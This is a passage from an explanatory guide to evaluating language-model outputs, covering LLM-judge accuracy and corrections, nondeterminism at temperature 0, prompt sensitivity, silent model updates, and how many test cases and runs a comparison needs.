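A judge that does well on one test also may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. One reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that small differences change the ranking, while on JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The tests also measure different skills, and some models are better at picking the answer people like, as MT-Bench requires, than the correct one, as JudgeBench requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took the top two places on both. The researchers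 had switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those judges might do better in normal use. The shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by having its staff grade a sample of its own replies and comparing candidate judges' grades with theirs.

### A judge that worked until the models improved

A judge that agrees with human graders on today's models may not do so on the next model. Human grading for the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance work, becomes more expensive as the test grows. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported on an attempt to automate that grading.

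The judge was an AI agent, more elaborate than the judges described so far. It opened the AI's work and the professional's work in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judges like this one, which go through an explicit process of checking, from judges that grade from a fixed prompt. The researchers tuned the judge on work from four earlier models, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. People had accepted 3.3% of that work, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for a pass until the judge accepted about the same share. They then ran it on two newer models.

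| Whose work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results. Yet the judge's ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. It put both newer models well above the earlier ones, and Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when people graded.

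The judge accepted bad work at least roughly four times as often on GPT-5.5's projects as on earlier models'. It accepted 17.9% of the GPT-5.5 projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, the remaining 11.65% of projects must be ones that people rejected. People rejected 93.75% of the projects, so the judge accepted at least 12% of the bad ones. On the earlier models it accepted only about 3% of all projects, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of the bad ones.

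The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that grading such a project takes much the same skill as doing it. One project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a grader has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. Today's agents are weak at operating professional software, so an AI judge is likely to miss the faults an AI worker tends to make. Earlier models may have failed in more obvious ways, which would explain why the tuning had seemed to work.

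A judge built on a newer model might well catch the fake bathroom, but it would also have to grade newer models' work, whose faults are harder to spot. The problem was milder in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where the automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

This argument applies less to tasks that are easier to check than to do. Anyone who reads the cracked-lid email carefully can see that Summary B reverses the request. But a judge that doesn't know consumer law can't tell whether a reply applies it correctly or makes a confident mistake.

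### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the results. Suppose staff grade a sample of replies and find that the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. These are its true-pass rate and its false-pass rate. The share of replies that the judge passes is then a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × true-pass rate + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

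Subtracting the false-pass rate from both sides gives:

observed rate − false-pass rate = true rate × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

So the true rate is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

If a judge passes 90% of good replies, 20% of bad replies and 55% of all replies, the true share of good replies is (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires the judge to be better than guessing. If the judge passes good and bad replies equally often, the formula divides by zero.

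Without the correction, the judge makes systems look more alike than they are. A system with a true rate of 50% shows up as 55%, and one with a true rate of 90% as 83%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 28.

The correction fails if the error rates change. Suppose the shop tries a newer model whose bad replies are more polished, so the judge passes 35% of them instead of 20%. If half of its replies are good, as with the old model, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 62.5%. Using the old error rates, the shop would correct this to (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 61%. The newer model is no better than the old one, but it appears to be 11 points better. The raw scores differ by only 7.5 points, so the correction has made the comparison worse.

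It did so because the formula divides by the difference between the two pass rates, which magnifies any mismatch. An error of one point becomes 1.4 points when the difference is 0.7, and ten points when it is 0.1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge ranked two small models in the wrong order and correcting its grades made the error larger. The models answered biology questions from an exam-style test with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, passing the right ones only 9 percentage points more often, compared with 38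 for Qwen.

The safe course is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system, but then the judge may save no human work. Suppose staff grade 200 of a system's replies, 100 good and 100 bad, to measure the error rates of the judge in the first example. Even with unlimited judge grades, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of 7.0 points. If the shop ignored the judge and had staff grade a random sample of 200 replies, the margin for the share of good replies would be 6.9 points.

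Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate better than one from the same number of human grades alone, although stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, where grading was easier, even a small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was accurate enough.

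### Adding a few human grades to many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human grades. Instead of estimating two error rates, it measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small sample, and then adjusts the judge's average on everything:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average on the outputs that people also graded)

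Suppose the judge grades 10,000 replies and passes 55%. Staff grade a random 200 of them and pass 102, or 51%, while the judge passes 112 of the same 200, or 56%. The judge's pass rate is five points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 55 − 5 = 50%. If the judge passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, the margin of error is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human grades alone. Without the judge, the shop would need about 330 human grades to get the same margin. The judge therefore reduces the human grading by about 40%, but the staff still have to do most of it.

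With a poor judge, this method can do worse than human grades alone, because it adds the judge's noise to the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight that depends on how well its grades predict the human ones:

estimate = human average + weight × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the outputs that people also graded)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In simulations, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found the weighted version more precise than the correction based on error rates, especially when the judge was poor.

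The method assumes that people grade a random sample of the outputs the estimate covers. If staff grade only the difficult emails, the adjustment will suit those emails and distort the estimate for the rest. For the same reason, the shop can't reuse the old system's adjustment for a new one. Suppose the new system gets 80% of its replies right and the judge's error rates stay at 90% and 20%. The judge passes 76%, which is now too low, but the old adjustment would subtract another five points and give 71%. The error-rate formula would give exactly 80%. Lee and colleagues prefer that formula for this reason. Fiedler prefers *PPI++* with new human grades for each model, because error rates often change. Fiedler's advice seems safer for comparing different models, given what happened with the Remote Labor Index. But in the biology test, even *PPI++* overstated Gemma's lead, correctly putting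 it ahead but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Both methods also treat the human grades as correct, which is doubtful where careful people disagree. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that evaluators choose what people will grade without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings, letting evaluators use the votes so far to decide which two models people should compare next.

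### Ranking, screening and absolute claims

The evidence for using language models as judges to rank systems is fairly good when the gaps are large and the systems fail in similar ways. The Remote Labor Index judge got the order mostly right even though its scores were far too high. A judge can probably compare two prompt templates for the same model safely, because their bad replies will tend to look alike. Comparing an old model with a new one is riskier, and Fiedler's biology test shows that a judge can reverse the order. Before switching models based on a judge's verdict, the shop should have people compare a sample of the replies.

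Screening means using the judge to decide which outputs people read. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily replies are bad and the judge has the error rates from the first example. It flags 40 of the bad replies and 95 of the good ones, so staff read 135 replies instead of 1,000 but miss ten bad ones. The reduced reading may justify those misses if the usual fault is a curt tone, but not if one of the missed replies ignores an injury. The shop should therefore send every email that mentions an injury to a person.

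The staff also need to read some of the replies that the judge passed, because otherwise they won't notice if its false-pass rate rises. If ten of the 865 replies that pass each day are bad, a random sample of 50 would contain fewer than one bad reply on average, so the shop would have to collect samples over several weeks.

A judge's raw score can't support an absolute claim, such as that 95% of replies are good enough to send. The shop needs recent human grades of a random sample of the same system's replies to support such a claim. The judge's scores can then narrow the margin of error somewhat, but the staff have to grade a new sample whenever the shop changes the model.

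## Why does the same prompt produce different outputs and scores?

Every grading method so far starts from an existing output. But a system can respond to the same email differently each time, so a grade describes only one run. If the shop's system summarises the cracked-lid email correctly on Monday but reverses the request on Tuesday, a shop that tested it only on Monday would trust it too much.

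### Sampling and temperature

The usual cause is next-token sampling. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature, T:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) / (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

Suppose only two tokens could plausibly start the summary, "Customer" with a score of 2 and "Buyer" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Customer" has a probability of 73% and "Buyer" 27%. At 0.5, dividing the scores by the temperature doubles the gap between them, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At 2, they are 62% and 38%. Temperature changes how often the program picks the less probable tokens, but never which token is most probable. The formula can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of 0 programs take the most probable token every time.

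Even if each token is unlikely to differ between runs, a long output is likely to differ somewhere. Suppose that at each step the model has a 99% chance of picking the same token as last time, provided all the earlier tokens matched. The chance of an identical output is then 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, for a 15-token summary, about 13% for a 200-token reply, and about 1 in 23,000 for a 1,000-token report.

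Once two outputs differ by a token, the model calculates all later probabilities from different text. This is often harmless. A summary that starts with "Buyer" instead of "Customer" will probably mean the same thing. But if the program picks "refund" after "Customer wants a", the rest of the summary is likely to fit a refund.

Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, though not always smoothly. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 mini the same data-science question at several temperatures. The answers ranged from 140 to 630 tokens at a temperature of 1.2, and from about 170 to 400 at 1.0. At 0.2, they still fell into two groups of different lengths.

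### Why temperature 0 still gives different texts

Even at temperature 0, where the program makes no random choices, the same prompt often produces different text because of how computers round numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it stores each number with a limited number of digits. A computer that kept only three digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234, and round it to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it would round to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, which gave 102 different totals.

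Running a language model involves many long sums, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. Models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel, and a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds up their partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The shop's email may get slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight because different numbers of people are using the server.

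The same prompt can produce different outputs because, in most software for running models, the result for one request depends on how many others are processed at the same time. Software that avoids this is called batch-invariant. The usual calculations for generating text are repeatable if the batch stays the same, but a user can't control who else sends a request. Many people had instead blamed cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, since the software adds up their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and got exactly the same result every time.

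### How a rounding error becomes a different sentence

These rounding errors are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the program chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have", and the answers diverged from there.

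The temperature formula explains why near-ties are so sensitive. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, widening the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises the leading token to 52.5%. If the leading token already has 99%, the same change raises it only to 99.1%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern with four small models on four types of GPU, running each setting 50 times. Rounding shifted the token scores by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 10% and 90%. About 90% of the tracked probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points.

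Longer texts are more likely to diverge because they contain more points where two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are correct, so this difference would hardly matter to a grader, but one such split is enough to change the rest of the text.

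When the company replaced the calculations with batch-invariant versions, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one calculation reduced that to 42 seconds.

The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, soon built on this work by adding a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that 50 trials of the same prompt gave between 1 and 18 different outputs in normal mode, depending on the test, and always one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of three software options. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

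### Different machines and more exact arithmetic

Batch invariance removes the effect of server load, but the same model can still give different results on another type of GPU or software version. Yuan and colleagues measured such effects by running four small models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also compared number formats, including BF16, a common 16-bit format for running models that keeps only two or three significant digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven.

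Accuracy varied the most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the 12 configurations of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write such long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points in BF16.

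Part of this is due to the test's small size, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same reasoning model's outputs diverged on more than 90% of problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Yet its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only about one point. Evidently, either most of the differing outputs reached the same final answer, or gains on some problems offset losses on others.

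FP32 reduces rounding errors but doesn't fix the order of the additions, so ties become rarer but still occur. It also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built a version that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

The evidence conflicts on which servers cause the most variation in token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones.

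### What a customer of a hosted model can control

If the shop runs a downloadable model on its own GPUs, it can choose the number format and switch on a deterministic mode, but it usually can't do either if it pays a provider to run the model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI instead lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in sampling, and gives them a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes on the company's side. OpenAI promises only that the outputs will be mostly consistent.

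Other researchers still had this problem with hosted models in 2026. For *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) had to repeat four failed requests to Sarvam-105B, and they noted in August that the model's provider was not deterministic at temperature 0. With a hosted model, the shop should therefore expect temperature 0 to reduce variation but not necessarily remove it, and measure what is left by sending the same 20 emails several times at different hours.

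### Rewording the prompt template

Rounding and sampling make the same system produce different outputs. Changing the prompt template creates a different system, which people easily overlook when the change looks trivial. For example, an employee might replace "Summarise this message in one sentence" with "In one sentence, say what this customer wants" and keep using last month's scores for the old prompt.

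The effect of wording doesn't average out over repeated runs, because every run uses the same wording. Suppose a model gets 84%, 79% and 86% of summaries right with three prompt templates that all seem fine. Five runs with the first template might all score within a point of 84%. That result would be precise for that template but a poor guide to how the model does with a different one.

Joshi and colleagues report that models that looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording of an instruction often failed when the researchers paraphrased it, reordered it or added noise. They argue that testing only one wording once hides how fragile a model is.

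Singh and Vempati found a much larger effect from a larger change. In their test, HEPToolBench, models prepare inputs for particle-physics software. They gave 42 set-ups of various models two versions of the prompt for each of five requests. In the first, the model had to write commands in the software's own syntax. In the second, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy, and a script turned these into commands. The models passed 21 of 210 attempts with the first version and 159 of 210 with the second, and 41 of the 42 set-ups had a higher average score with the second version.

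This comparison was a little unfair because the grading scripts ignored stray formatting around the fields but failed commands that had it. The researchers therefore regraded the answers of 17 locally run models, applying the same rule to both versions. With strict grading, the models passed 2 of 85 attempts when writing commands and 20 of 85 when filling in fields. With lenient grading, they passed 11 and 72. The prompt's advantage held under both grading rules, but ignoring stray formatting was enough to raise the score for commands from 2 passes to 11.

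If the shop has settled on one prompt template, it only needs to test that one, and to retest it after any edit. If it wants to claim that one model summarises emails better than another, it should try several reasonable wordings with both models.

### Silent model updates

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name, which Joshi and colleagues list among the reasons identical requests can give different outputs over time. Singh and Vempati call their results a dated snapshot, partly because the names of hosted models may later refer to different models. A provider could also switch to a cheaper, less precise version of the same model. Fu and colleagues cite work on detecting such substitutions by comparing outputs, which is harder when an unchanged model's outputs also vary.

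The shop can notice such updates by rerunning its fixed set of test emails every week, not only after its own changes. Suppose the share of good summaries normally lies between 83% and 87%, then drops to 76%. One week at 76% might be bad luck, but four in a row suggest that something has changed. The change may be in the LLM judge, which is often a hosted model too. The shop can check by having the judge regrade some summaries saved in an earlier month. The judge has probably changed if their grades are now lower, while the fault probably lies with the summariser if their grades are the same.

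The shop can avoid this problem by running the model itself, since it can then keep the same model files for as long as it likes. If it uses a hosted model, it should at least record the date, the full model name and any fingerprint next to each output.

### How much the scores move

Different outputs can get the same score. Singh and Vempati had one small model answer the same physics request 100 times. All 100 answers failed, each with at least one syntax or format error, so a pass/fail score would show no variation. But only some of the answers also got the physics wrong, either 46 or 58 depending on how the researchers counted missing details.

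More often, single results change while the average hardly moves. In the same study, ten models did all 28 main tasks five times each, and a fixed script graded the answers. The standard deviation of a model's average score was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet 49 of the 280 model-task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others. The average is therefore good enough for a rough comparison of models, but one run is weak evidence about whether a model can do a particular task.

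Scores vary less between runs when a test has many cases. *MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system for chatbots on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations. Across six runs with GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the highest and lowest overall scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. In the smallest category, which has 96 questions, the difference was 6.25 points, or six questions.

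Even 0.84 points can matter when researchers compare similarly good versions of a system. Li and colleagues also tried other values for three settings and found that their default scored highest, at 78.12%. But one alternative scored 77.79%, and the default had scored as low as 77.86% in another run. The larger drops, such as 1.63 points for one value, are harder to attribute to chance.

Scores can also vary far more between runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, which tests whether agents can use software tools to carry out 95 tasks. The agent passed 55 tasks in its worst run and 73 in its best.

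| Test | Cases | Runs | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, all questions | 1,540 | 6 | 77.9% | 78.7% | 0.35 points |
| LoCoMo, smallest category | 96 | 6 | 43.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 points |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 23 | 57.9% | 76.8% | 5.4 points |

Standard deviations are a fairer comparison than the gap between the best and worst run, because that gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Having more cases can explain why scores vary less on all of LoCoMo than on its smallest category, but not why they vary more than twice as much on LiveMCPBench as on that category, since the two have almost the same number of cases.

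One likely reason is that the agent takes many steps per task, and an early difference can change the steps that follow. Another is that the grading can vary. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini by default, writes a new list of key points for each task and then grades the agent's work against it. The list can be stricter in one run than in the next, and the judge may also decide a borderline case differently, so the same work can get different scores.

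If each task had independently had a 69% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the score across runs would have been about 4.7 points, slightly less than the actual 5.4. So either very few tasks consistently passed or consistently failed, or something in certain runs, such as a service fault, affected many tasks at once.

Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that these reruns can't separate the agent's share of the variation from the judge's. The shop can separate them for its own system. It can have the judge grade one saved set of summaries five times, which measures the judge's inconsistency alone. Then it can generate the summaries five times and grade them all, which measures both together. If the first spread of scores is nearly as large as the second, a better judge or rubric will help more than further runs of the summariser.

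More runs also don't correct grading mistakes that recur every time. When experts checked the LiveMCPBench verdicts on 95 tasks, they disagreed with 29. Averaging over 23 runs would give a steady score, but that score would still include some of those mistakes.

### When one run is close to a coin toss

An average over many tasks can hide a few that are very unstable. Ni and colleagues looked for them by asking GPT-4o each of 41 data-science questions 100 times at a temperature of 1. They scored each answer on whether it was complete, whether its result was correct and whether its code ran, then measured how much the scores varied for each type of question. On their scale, 0 means every run got the same score, and 1 means half the runs got the top score and half got the bottom one.

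Easy questions about preparing data scored 0, medium questions about drawing charts scored 0.99, and hard questions about fitting predictive models scored 1.00. The researchers describe a single run of the medium and hard questions as close to a coin toss. An evaluator who ran one of these questions once would record either a success or a failure, and either result would be misleading.

Some of these extreme figures must rest on very few questions, because the 41 questions cover many types of task and three levels of difficulty. Ni and colleagues ran the tests between March and June 2025, and they don't claim that newer models are as unstable.

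Their detailed results also show that repeated answers to a question can be consistent in one respect and vary in another. In 100 answers to a question about fitting a straight line to data, 92% had the right numbers and 99% explained the slope correctly, but 51% left out the p-value, a standard measure of statistical significance. The shop's summaries could likewise always mention the cracked lid but mention the customer's dislike of a refund only half the time.

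### Does forcing determinism help?

The shop could get the same score every time by setting the temperature to 0 and running the model in deterministic mode. But this would only repeat one draw, so the shop would learn nothing about the other outputs the model could produce.

Suppose that at the temperature the shop uses for real customers, the system summarises the cracked-lid email correctly in 70% of runs and reverses the request in 30%. If the shop fixes the seed, it will get the same summary every time, either correct or reversed, depending on the seed. The spread between runs falls to zero either way, but the system is as unreliable as before.

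Testing at temperature 0 doesn't measure that 70% either. The shop will see a correct summary every time if the model's top token at the decisive step is "replacement", and never if it is "refund". So the shop should test at the temperature it will use for customers.

If the shop also serves customers at temperature 0 in deterministic mode, the test shows exactly what the system will do with those test emails, and repeating it is pointless. The shop still needs to test many different emails, because new ones may be worded differently. When a customer writes "The lid was broken" instead of "The lid was cracked", the model may choose differently between two almost equally likely words in its reply.

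Determinism is useful for other purposes. When a summary is wrong, a developer can reproduce the exact failure and look for its cause. When the shop edits the software around the model, any change in the output must come from the edit. An auditor who wants to know why a customer received a certain reply can generate it again. Thinking Machines Lab also warns against using the system's randomness as a reason to ignore small numerical differences, since they may hide real faults.

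Joshi and colleagues make the strongest case against determinism. They accept that it helps with debugging, regression tests and audits, but oppose making it the default. They argue that a language model represents a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, and that one fixed output per prompt misrepresents it. An evaluator who sees only that output may miss a correct solution that the model finds in a third of its attempts, or a dangerous answer that it gives in one of a hundred. They also point to methods that need variety, such as having a model solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer.

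They propose two looser goals. Distributional reproducibility means that the mix of outputs stays the same, so a system that gets an email right in 70% of runs this week also does so next week. Semantic stability means that the wording may vary but the meaning and the outcome do not. Semantic stability matters most for the shop's summaries because the support staff don't care whether a summary begins with "Buyer" or "Customer".

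The measurements by Yuan and colleagues support repeated sampling. In a single run at temperature 0 in BF16, the 7B reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across configurations. When they averaged 64 sampled answers per problem, also in BF16, the standard deviation across six configurations was only 0.37 points. It was 0.74 in FP32, so the more exact arithmetic brought no visible benefit with that much averaging. They recommend several sampled runs when there is enough compute, and FP32 when only a single run at temperature 0 is possible.

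Joshi and colleagues are really objecting to relying on one output, which deterministic software doesn't require. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, even at temperatures above 0. The shop could summarise each email with seeds 1 to 20 to get 20 separate draws, then repeat any of them exactly if something goes wrong. Twenty draws may still miss a rare fault. If the system reverses a customer's request in one run out of 50, there is only a 33% chance that it will do so at least once in 20 runs.

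A shop that uses a hosted model may not be able to reproduce its outputs, but it can save them all. It can then show an auditor the exact text a customer received, and have new graders assess it, even after the provider has retired the model.

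## How many test cases and repeated runs does a comparison need?

A shop with a limit of 1,000 summaries can summarise 1,000 emails once each or 200 emails five times each. Using 1,000 different emails gives a much more precise estimate of how well the system will do on future emails, even though the system may get the same email right on one run and wrong on the next.

### Two sources of spread

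Suppose the system summarises 60% of the shop's emails correctly on every run, gets 20% wrong on every run, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20% right. A correct summary scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Scores vary because some emails are harder than others and because runs on the same email can differ. Statisticians measure each kind of spread by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The emails' own averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the between-case variance is:

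0.6 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.16

Only the undecided emails contribute to the within-case variance. Each of their runs differs from the email's average by 0.5, so the within-case variance is 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05.

Averaging R independent runs on an email divides the within-case variance by R but leaves the differences between emails as they were. Averaging over C randomly chosen emails then divides everything by C:

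variance of the average score = (between-case variance + within-case variance / R) / C

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true average over an unlimited number of emails. For 200 emails with one run each, it is √(0.21 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. About 95% of such tests give an average within twice that distance of the true one.

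| Emails | Runs per email | Summaries | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | endless | endless | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Running each of the 200 emails four more times lowers the standard error by only 0.3 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 2.8. Using the same 1,000 summaries to cover 1,000 different emails halves the standard error.

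Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't avoid this. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a lower temperature may just move variance from the runs to the cases. The shop's system would give each undecided email the same summary every time. If half of those summaries were right, the within-case variance would fall to 0 but the between-case variance would rise to 0.21, and the standard error would still be 3.2 points.

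The shop can estimate both variances by running each email twice. If the system gets an email right with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice that email's within-case variance. So if 20 of 200 emails get one pass and one fail, the within-case variance is about half of 10%, or 0.05. With an average score of 0.70, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.16 between emails.

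### Which emails the score describes

This calculation treats the 200 emails as a sample of everything customers might write. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, calls a system's score across all such cases its generalized accuracy, and its score on only the cases in the test its benchmark accuracy. If the shop cared only about those 200 emails, differences in their difficulty would add no uncertainty. The variance would then be the within-case variance divided by the total number of runs. With five runs per email, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

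Evaluators often mistakenly treat the 1,000 outputs as 1,000 unrelated cases, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. That is too small for future emails, where the correct value is 2.9, and too large for these 200 emails, where it is 0.7.

NIST also found that tests with the same average score can differ in where their variance comes from. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. When a question was repeated, the models answered more consistently on the table problems than on the logic questions, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the logic questions.

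Some published margins of error reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, so they are too narrow for claims about other tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents. The published margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

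Emails may also come in related groups. If one bad delivery prompts five similar complaints, a system that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. When scores within groups of m emails have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the average over 200 emails is only as precise as one over about 67 unrelated emails. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

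### What repetition buys on a coding test

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically tests submitted code. Each model tried each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. The researchers then ranked the models, allowing for the chance that other problems would have given different scores. At 95% confidence, they couldn't distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, or the top three models from one another.

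More runs would have helped only a little. Endless repetition can reduce the variance of a score by at most this factor:

1 + within-case variance / between-case variance

For the shop's system it is 1 + 0.05/0.16 = 1.31. The median in the study was 1.34, so endless runs would narrow a typical model's margin of error by 14%, and the largest reduction for any model would be 23%. The limit is low because models were mostly consistent. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never.

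New cases can cost far more than new runs, though, because someone has to find each case, check it and perhaps write a reference answer. A fixed budget buys fewer cases if each one also has to pay for several runs. Zhou and colleagues put this trade-off into the variance formula and solved for the number of runs that gives the smallest variance:

best number of runs = √((within-case variance × cost of a case) / (between-case variance × cost of a run))

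Suppose preparing an email costs the shop £2, and generating and automatically grading one summary costs 5p. The formula gives √12.5, or about 3.5 runs per email. With £400, the shop could run 195 emails once, for a standard error of 3.3 points, or 181 emails four times, for 3.1 points. Ten runs on 160 emails would give 3.2 points, so the exact number of runs hardly matters. If the shop pays a person £1 to grade each summary, the formula gives less than one run, so the shop should run each email once and spend the rest on more emails.

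Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs, mainly to estimate the two variances, and then using the rest of the budget on new problems. Their figures may not carry over to summaries, because they tested code with an automatic checker, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature or more problems of middling difficulty would probably raise the within-case variance. An LLM judge that grades the same summary differently each time would also raise it. The formula still applies, but the shop needs to use its own variances.

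### An audit that relied on repeated runs

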